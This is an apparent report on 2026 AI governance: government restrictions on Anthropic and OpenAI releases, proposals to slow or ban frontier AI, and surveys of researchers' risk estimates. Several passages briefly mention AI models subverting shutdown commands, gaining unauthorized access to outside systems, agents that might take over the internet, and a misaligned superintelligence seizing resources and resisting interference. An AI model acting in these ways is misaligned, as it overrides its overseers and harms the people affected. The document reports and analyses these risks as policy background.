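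Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, but that this order did not meet those standards. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general would have had to persuade a court before stopping a release, whereas the federal order took effect immediately. The argument for acting that fast is that a court might take weeks to consider a danger that could spread in hours. The letter also gave no details, which the need for speed does not explain.

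Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models and faster warnings about misuse. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* predicted that government involvement in leading developers' releases would become normal. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, Fortune, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

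Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging bypasses. The draft scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. A published scale would let outsiders see whether officials and companies treated similar cases alike, although the companies drafting it would have their own products rated on it.

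### GPT-5.6 and the permission nobody gave

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Anthropic's public model was still offline. OpenAI offered three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group of organisations. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government had asked for the limited preview and that OpenAI had told officials who was taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the group included around 20 companies and that the government had approved them.

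OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a general release but did not want it to become normal. It argued that limited access keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems and from other users. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to help defenders, so the two companies gave the same reason for opposite policies. Anthropic gave priority to the companies whose software everyone else depends on, while OpenAI was thinking of the many organisations that a short list of partners would leave out. The models also differed. OpenAI judged Sol better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and thought its safeguards would limit misuse.

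OpenAI described Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws. It released Sol to the public on 9 July, 93 days after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Withholding a model therefore gives defenders extra time only until a competitor releases a comparable one. In this case, they had roughly the 90 days the software industry allows for fixing a single flaw, though Sol's safeguards may have kept attackers from using its full abilities.

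It is unclear who decided when the public could use GPT-5.6. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" after government tests and meetings. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide when to release their models, and that Trump's order of 2 June rules out compulsory federal licences. According to Fortune (2026), that order called for a voluntary system in which companies could show new models to the government up to 30 days before release.

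OpenAI agreed to its "voluntary" limits two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw a product. A developer in that position might reasonably doubt that it was free to refuse. This informal pressure lets officials respond to an unfamiliar danger without waiting for Congress. But if no one admits to making a decision, a company has nothing to appeal, and researchers can't examine the reasons for it.

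### When forecasters expect a government to step in

The June 2026 wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of AI specialists and other forecasters, ran from 19 May to 10 June and closed two days before the directive. It included a question about when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

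Forecasters who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a sign that models were already dangerous enough to restrict. They thought the European Union might act first, using powers under its AI Act that would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought that voluntary restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary. They added that governments usually regulate how people use a product instead of stopping its release. The two groups could agree about the danger, because they differed over whether a company's caution makes a government more or less likely to act.

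The directive of 12 June did not count because the question concerned a system's initial release, and Anthropic had already released both models. The forecast therefore covers only some of the ways a government can restrict a model. Someone who gave a low probability for 2026 was not necessarily wrong about June, even though hundreds of millions of people had lost access to a product.

GPT-5.6 came closer to meeting the institute's criteria, because the government intervened before the public release. The institute said it would check whether such actions qualified. The median forecaster had given the event an even chance of happening by 2030. If a government request is enough, it may have happened within weeks of the survey, but if only a binding order counts, the White House's denial suggests that it did not.

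## Banning or slowing frontier AI, the proposals of 2025 and 2026

Holding back a finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, leaves its developer free to train a stronger one. Four proposals from October 2025 to September 2026 dealt with the development of models. In the mildest, employees of AI companies asked a government to prepare for a possible slowdown. The most severe would send people to prison for building superintelligence.

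### What each proposal would stop

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Bengio and Hinton signed it. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence but would leave companies free to sell and improve weaker systems. It does not specify who would enforce the ban or how a developer could tell in advance that its next model would be superintelligent.

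The employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories wanted governments to have the means to slow automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Amodei signed that statement and went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though he did not want training to stop. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's might be able to take over the internet. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first get permanent, employee-like access to every frontier company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an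 agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same month. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced AI development". After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The bill has not become law.

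| Proposal | What would stop | Who would have to act | What would lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support |
| Pacing the Frontier | Nothing yet | The US government, with other countries | Not applicable |
| We Must Pace the Frontier | Progress too fast for safety work to keep up | Each company, then companies together, then governments | Adequate time to make each model safe, with confirmation from outside evaluators |
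| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, permanently; advanced AI development, temporarily | Congress and a new federal agency | For the ban, nothing; for the pause, a working agency with rules and a process for reviewing models |

The bill's reach depends on its definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September they were describing superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A model that equalled human specialists in programming, mathematics and law might meet the first definition but not the second. Both versions also cover any system capable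 of disempowering humanity.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection has some merit. MeriTalk reports that the bill would prohibit systems able to subvert shutdown commands, and that Sanders' office justified it by citing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had gained access to outside systems without permission. Supporters can reply that the law should catch the first models with dangerous abilities, and that the new agency could supervise the removal of such an ability without requiring the whole model to be destroyed. But supporters who argue this concede that the bill would restrict existing technology as well as a future superintelligence.

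### When a restriction would end

The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months. That period is easy to verify, but its end wouldn't show that AI had become safer. The Statement on Superintelligence sets a more relevant condition for lifting its ban, scientific agreement on safety, but doesn't name anyone to judge whether it has been met. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes experts as split between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who put it above 90%. If he is right, many experts would have to change their minds to reach broad agreement. It is also unclear whether the ban would stay in place if a tenth of researchers still opposed lifting it.

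The Act's temporary pause would end once an agency exists and has published rules, which outsiders can easily verify. This test doesn't depend on whether anyone has learned to control advanced AI. An administration that wanted faster development could end the pause with weak rules, and a Congress that refused to fund the agency could prolong it indefinitely.

Amodei would let companies proceed once evaluators had confirmed that the companies had taken adequate time, so the decision would depend on what evaluators can test. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, wrote beside his signature on the July statement that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters". If he is right, evaluators could confirm that a company had followed its procedures without knowing whether the model was safe.

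### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier", and why

The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the text, stresses that the signatories were asking the government to prepare for coordination, not to change the pace now.

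*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the public list from the day it appeared, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The other 18 came from smaller AI companies and a few large ones such as Microsoft and Amazon. A day later, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave a higher count, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August.

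The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta but were a small part of the workforce. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, divided the signatures by each company's number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. These percentages don't measure support, because many employees may never have seen the statement and the totals include staff who don't work on models. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement, so their employees risked less by signing than those who had backed SB 1047 against their employer's wishes.

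Seventy signatories added public comments, which differed on questions the statement left open. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous but expected it could become so. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely, and wanted time to deal with economic and cultural shocks as well as to prevent catastrophe.

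Some signatories were wary of the tools they requested. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but that a planned attempt would be better than a sudden one during a crisis. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, thought pacing might never be necessary. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Lauren Deason of Meta supported the effort but wanted much more clarity about what pacing would mean.

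The comments most useful as evidence came from people describing their own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the Anthropic team that trains the models underlying Claude, wrote that the models were doing more of the team's work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments, and that this had significantly sped up its progress. Alex Cloud, another Anthropic researcher, had written his own code a year earlier and now only gave instructions. Both are better placed than most outsiders to report that this trend has begun, though they can't know how far it will go.

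Soares thought the statement was still too soft. He compared its opening, which presents AI's benefits as likely but not guaranteed, to engineers praising a bridge's effect on commuting when they disagree about whether it will collapse. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either a few break-ins or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz replied on thezvi that the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because it let people sign without agreeing on the size of the danger. The 2023 extinction statement had attracted signatories in the same way.

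### From an immediate ban to no slowdown

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence now. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that engineers do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the output scores well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system is aiming for. Training selects for good behaviour during training, so the system's aims may differ from the intended ones in new conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because it supplied energy. Humans later invented sweeteners that supply none. They argue that a superintelligence with aims even slightly different from ours would have reason to take the resources people depend on and to prevent people from interfering, and that engineers could not learn from a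 first failure that killed everyone.

They conclude that every country has to stop, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They want international monitoring of the most advanced chips, and suggest that nobody should hold more than eight of the best chips of 2024 unmonitored.

Amodei disputes that present ignorance makes failure nearly certain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that good choices can make it very small. He also thinks that current models let researchers study dangerous behaviour before it becomes catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive problems to appear only in systems strong enough to win a conflict with their makers. The main disagreement is therefore about whether lessons from weaker models still apply to much stronger ones. In *On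 Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei mostly asserts, without arguing, that they will apply with good practice and moderate caution.

Other researchers prioritized coordination. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted companies to start by disclosing more about their largest training runs and internal use of AI, while governments built the capacity to verify an international agreement. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, and he thought the July statement kept a ban possible. Vie McCoy, another OpenAI signatory, however, opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause.

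A developer can also restrain itself without waiting for others. Mowshowitz thought each company would benefit from moving staff and computing power into safety work, and that any company unable to meet basic safety requirements should stop training until it could. Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This is some evidence that a leading company can stop briefly on its own, though a short halt after an accident is a much smaller sacrifice than staying behind for years.

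Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who had signed the July statement, resigned and warned publicly that AI could soon wipe out humanity if nobody reined it in. His resignation shows how strongly he holds this view, but it doesn't show that the view is correct. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits the resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream. Researchers who share Coxon's fears but stay at their companies believe they can do more good inside.

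Narayanan and Kapoor favour continuing development and strengthening society's defences, for the reasons they gave in the dispute over open weights. Several signatories also wanted development to continue for now, but with a way to halt it in an emergency. Others oppose any slowdown. Ng and LeCun took that position on the 2023 letter. Among company heads, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed with the 2026 calls, while Altman, Musk and Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's plan.

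### Rivals and China

Axios described the companies, each afraid to slow down alone, as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. But some company heads have made statements that, if sincere, mean they would not want to race against rivals who had stopped. In January 2026 Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Amodei gave a similar answer about slowing down in February, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

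Beliefs about the danger can turn one situation into the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10, while each side loses 100 in a catastrophe. One side's expected results are then as follows.

| Chance of catastrophe | Both pause | This side races alone | The rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% if one side races, 10% if both do | 0 | 5 | −15 | −10 |
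| 15% if one side races, 20% if both do | 0 | −5 | −25 | −20 |

At the lower risk, racing is better whether the rival pauses (5 against 0) or races (−10 against −15). Both sides therefore race, and an agreement would need penalties to hold. At the higher risk, each side still races if the other does, but prefers to pause if the other pauses, so reliable information about the rival could be enough for an agreement to hold. If the prize for winning were raised to 30, however, racing while the rival paused would bring 15 even at the higher risk, and each side would again prefer to race.

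The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more general model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. The model varies the gap between the two sides, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Depending on these, both sides pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. In the model, the last problem ends if the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, but not if it gets fewer chips.

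Amodei relies heavily on the limits on chip sales to China that he had already called for in July. He expects them to let American companies slow down without losing their lead. The newspaper sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at once. The two aims are compatible if the United States uses its lead to slow down, since a country that is two years ahead can devote one of those years to safety. The political difficulty is that tighter controls give the Chinese government less reason to believe that the slowdown is about safety, and Alberto reports that Beijing dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook".

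Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads will shape the rules for its use. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much, and why that lead would decide a conflict. In terms of the table, he doubts the prize is as large as Amodei assumes. President Trump, who rejected a slowdown, takes the opposite view and has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Agreement will be very hard if leaders in both countries believe that, even if they accept that AI is dangerous.

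The United States and China have cooperated a little. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's decision to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In his first, he set out four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The lower levels could be useful even if the two countries never reached the higher ones.

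### Checking that others have slowed down

An agreement between rivals depends on what each can observe the other doing. The New Indian Express points to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. Training a more powerful AI model is also hard to detect, because a data centre doing it looks from outside much like one answering customers' questions.

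Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement is especially hard to check. He compares it to the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but nobody has an instrument for measuring how fast AI is improving itself. Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on research inputs such as computing power. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can even measure where the frontier is, though he still prefers the idea of pacing to that of a pause.

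Evaluators inside a company could see much that satellites can't, including training plans and how much research AI agents do. They could also compare the company's practices with its promises. This might work well among American companies, but it would be much harder between hostile governments, since each would have to admit inspectors it suspected of spying.

The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would be easier to verify in one respect, because inspectors would look for large collections of advanced chips rather than judge whether a permitted laboratory was advancing too quickly. But the ban would require far more inspection of ordinary business, because companies use the same chips for harmless work. Better training methods would also let developers do more with fewer chips, so the limit on chips would have to fall over time.

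### Stockpiled computing power

A pause could end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year. If developers stop training for two years but keep buying chips, they can start again with four times as much. Without the pause, they would probably have built an intermediate model after the first year, and researchers could have studied its faults before the next one. Machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose made this argument in the 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, and added that safety research needs access to capable models.

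The argument applies mainly to a pause that covers only training. Governments could also limit chips or data centres, and Sanders has introduced a separate proposal with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on AI data centres. Governments could also lift the restriction in steps, allowing each larger model only after evaluators had studied the last one. Amodei's plan reduces the problem too, because companies would keep training models and researchers would keep getting new ones to examine.

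Limits on hardware would still not stop people from inventing better training methods, so Yudkowsky and Soares would also prohibit publishing research that makes powerful AI easier to build. Even researchers who fear superintelligence may think this goes too far, since it would restrict what scientists can say to each other as well as what companies can build.

### Control over the pace

Anyone with the authority to stop AI development would hold great power. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines signed the July statement although he believed many pause proposals would concentrate control in a few hands. He thought a mechanism invented during a crisis would be worse than one designed in advance. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI worried that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced abilities into private systems, which only a few people could use or examine. This objection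 also applies to the restrictions of 2026, since developers kept their strongest models for themselves and selected partners.

Continuing without a slowdown can also concentrate power, if automated research lets one company move far ahead of others. A regulator's power should therefore be compared with that company's. People will judge this comparison differently depending on whether they trust courts and elections to restrain the regulator.

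A related worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that this is the usual outcome. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the speed of progress could keep the leading companies ahead, especially if governments exempted them from competition law so they could agree on the limit, as Amodei proposes.

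Some evidence makes it harder to explain Amodei's whole plan as self-serving, although Anthropic still has a commercial interest in it. Amodei wants binding legislation as well as voluntary agreements, and thezvi notes that he opposes a broad federal override of state laws, which companies often seek. Outside evaluators would also make it easier to catch Anthropic breaking its promises. The charge of self-interest is weaker against the Sanders bill, which could destroy the leading companies' most valuable future products.

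### What delay costs, and to whom

Even a slowdown that worked perfectly could lead to more deaths if it delayed cures. This is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He expects AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but he supports a slowdown because he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk from AI.

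The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the harm from delay more weight in his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die without it. If people have 40 more years to live on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, then building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. A 3% chance of living 1,400 more years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 they would have otherwise.

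This calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it. Whether to delay it depends on how quickly the risk is falling. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, then counting only people alive now, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. By that standard, someone who expects a year of safety research to lower the risk from 10% to 7% should support the delay, while someone who expects it to lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points should oppose it. Bostrom finds that, under many assumptions, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

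Counting future generations changes the result. Bostrom deliberately left them out of the 2026 paper, but he counted them in his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* and concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because so many people could live in the future. The two papers do not contradict each other, since they count different people. An expert who cares equally about everyone who might ever live will therefore accept a long delay for a tiny gain in safety, which an expert who cares mainly about patients alive today may reject.

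Delay also affects living people unequally, since an old or seriously ill person may lose their only chance of a cure while a healthy child can probably wait. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and humanity has not consented to the risk of building superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence makes strong public support a condition for going ahead, whereas a calculation of average lifespans ignores whether people agreed to the risk. Even with a 90% chance of extinction, Bostrom's simple calculation favours building superintelligence over never building it, because a 10% chance of living 1,400 years averages 140 years, more than the 40 expected without it. Someone can accept both the forecast and the arithmetic and still reject that bet.

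## Large surveys of AI researchers

Four surveys from 2023 to 2026 give a broader picture of opinion in the field than the public letters and essays of 2025 and 2026, because surveys also reach researchers who would never sign a letter. But their best-known results seem to conflict. In one survey, nearly half of the researchers thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparable. In another, only 3% named that kind of disaster as their greatest worry.

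### The pace researchers preferred in 2023

Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in October 2023, and 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working addresses replied. A journal published the results only in October 2025, so readers can easily mistake them for current opinion, but the respondents answered before SB 1047, Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in. Opinion was already changing quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers expected an even chance that machines could outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

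One question asked how fast AI should advance worldwide in the following five years for respondents to feel "most optimistic for humanity's future".

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more respondents preferred faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%). Seven months after the pause letter, only 5% chose "much slower", the answer closest to a pause.

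Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which ruled out careful developers stopping while reckless ones overtook them. Someone worried about that could choose "somewhat slower" and still oppose any pause that a government was likely to propose, so the 35% probably overstates support for an actual slowdown.

On another question, 70% of respondents said society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it had. About two-thirds did not prefer slower AI progress, so at least a third must have held both views, assuming similar groups answered the two questions.

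### Three questions about extinction

Each respondent also received one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", chosen at random.

| What respondents estimated | Number of respondents | Gave at least 10% | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 51% | 10% |
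| The chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second set of answers should be no higher than the first. The difference of four percentage points could be due to chance in samples of this size. Comparing the medians makes the difference look much larger, as if a change of wording had doubled the estimated danger. Many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once just over half of the group answers 10% or more.

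Averages can mislead in a similar way. All respondents also estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The median was 5%, but a minority of high answers pulled the mean up to 9%. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group still gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so the answers don't divide the field neatly into optimists and pessimists.

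Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, complained to Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. The question about control does name loss of control as a general cause, but it doesn't explain how that would lead to disaster. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Katja Grace defends the survey, concedes that the wording combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying. Grace thinks the answers are still useful because people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about such risks.

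### Whether worried researchers were more likely to answer

Critics have suspected that researchers who fear AI were more eager to take part. But the invitation was vague about the subject, and 95% of those who answered anything finished the survey, so few can have quit at the questions about extinction. AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median estimate was also 5%.

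That is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the result. It is also a reason to be cautious about using the number as a forecast, since some people in the group could not remember ever having thought about the subject.

The team used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. The shortage of industry researchers matters because the disputes are largely about what companies should do. People in Asia also replied less often, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates gave higher estimates of the risk, so fuller participation might have raised the survey's overall estimate.

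None of this measures the opinions of people who declined to take part. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who had declined that year's survey for their reasons and heard from twelve. Two said they had declined partly to prevent the effects they expected such research to have, including campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve answers are too few to estimate how common this motive is, but they show that opponents of a slowdown can have a reason not to take part.

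### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked researchers about their worries instead of probabilities. They criticised the survey by Grace's team for treating respondents as experts who could predict the future, which they thought hid the variety of opinion in the field. They invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers on a preprint site, where researchers post work before or without formal review. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and offered no payment.

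The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, based on all 7,595 people who started the survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, based on only the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. About 77% of those 4,260 worked at universities or research organisations.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. They concluded that AI researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and worry mainly about what people will do with it.

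The 3.4% depends heavily on how the team categorized the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with the 3.4%, these make up as much as 12% of the answers, more than malicious use. The total could be lower, because some answers may be counted twice and others have little to do with extinction. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% gives an incomplete picture because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

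But the other categories can be merged too, and nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The broader finding, that more researchers worry first about people's use of AI than about AI escaping control, therefore still holds when the answers are grouped differently. However, someone who wrote "malicious use" may have been thinking of an engineered pandemic, which could itself be a catastrophe.

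Four in ten survey respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). Just over half thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most tasks, was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed that AGI was inevitable to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but also much more likely to want the fastest possible development. The respondents with that worry may not be the same ones who wanted speed. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers want to slow AI simply because they expect it to become powerful.

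Most respondents also agreed that advanced models should be open source. Of all the questions in these surveys, this was the closest to one about a deployment restriction. The team deliberately left "open source" undefined, so one person may have meant publishing the weights and another the code or training data. The question also did not mention models with dangerous abilities. A researcher could agree that advanced models should be open source and still support Amodei's demand for tests before release.

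### Estimates of catastrophe with and without safeguards

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues surveyed a wider range of specialists in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the 272 experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

The panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. With "pragmatic" safeguards, it was above 5% for all 24 and remained above 10% for five: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

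These figures allow a rough estimate of r, the share of a risk that an intervention removes. The panel put the chance that competition between developers or states would cause a catastrophe at 16.6% without new safeguards. With them, the figure must have fallen to between 5% and 10%, so the experts on average expected the safeguards to remove between 40% and 70% of that risk. For dangerous capabilities, the chance was 21.5% without the safeguards and still above 10% with them, so the expected reduction was at most a little over half.

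Those are large effects, but the study did not rate individual safeguards, so experts could have credited different ones, such as outside testing or better computer security. Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech, one of the study's leaders, said in a statement from the University of Queensland (2026) that laws and treaties may become necessary because competition gives companies and governments little reason to slow down. That is his interpretation of the findings, and the panel did not vote on it.

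The averages also hide disagreement among the experts. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual answers can lie far outside it. Risks to the welfare of AI systems were difficult to rate partly because the scale had no category for harm to an AI, and several experts said their ratings reflected doubts about the framing more than a judgement of the risk.

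Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. A cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe in their study. The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid.

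### The Cybernews survey of October 2026

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026, soon after Amodei called for slower progress. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 39.2% wanted to slow the development of frontier systems, 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily, and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But the 54.9% majority exists only when those who favoured slowing are counted with those who favoured stopping, and the two groups may not support each other's policy. For example, someone who wants evaluators to keep studying new models could favour slower development and oppose a halt.

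The sample is also small. Even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random, the margin of error on the 54.9% would be about ten percentage points, so the true share could be below half. Participants had to have published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, and preprints counted. Playtech does not explain how Cybernews found them or how many people declined. Only 21.4% came from North America, where most of the companies that a slowdown would affect are based. The survey is therefore weak evidence that most AI researchers want a slowdown, though it shows that the view extends beyond company employees and campaigners.

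### Why the results seem to conflict

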